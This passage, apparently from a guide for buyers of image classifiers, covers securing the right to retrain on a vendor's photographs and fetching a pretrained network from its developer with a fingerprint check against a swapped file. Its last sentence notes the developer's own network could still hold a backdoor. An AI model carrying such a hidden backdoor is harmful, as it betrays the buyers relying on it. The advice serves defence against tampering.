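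In-house training also requires staff, computers and the legal right to use the photographs. A buyer who may want to train in-house should secure that right in the original contract, because a vendor with the only copy of the data has little reason to sell the right cheaply later.

The buyer usually can't retrain the pretrained network that the classifier starts from, since the original training may have required millions of pictures or, for a language model, trillions of words. But the buyer can choose the network, get it directly from the developer and check its fingerprint against the published one. These steps rule out a file swapped by the contractor, though the developer's own version could still contain a backdoor.
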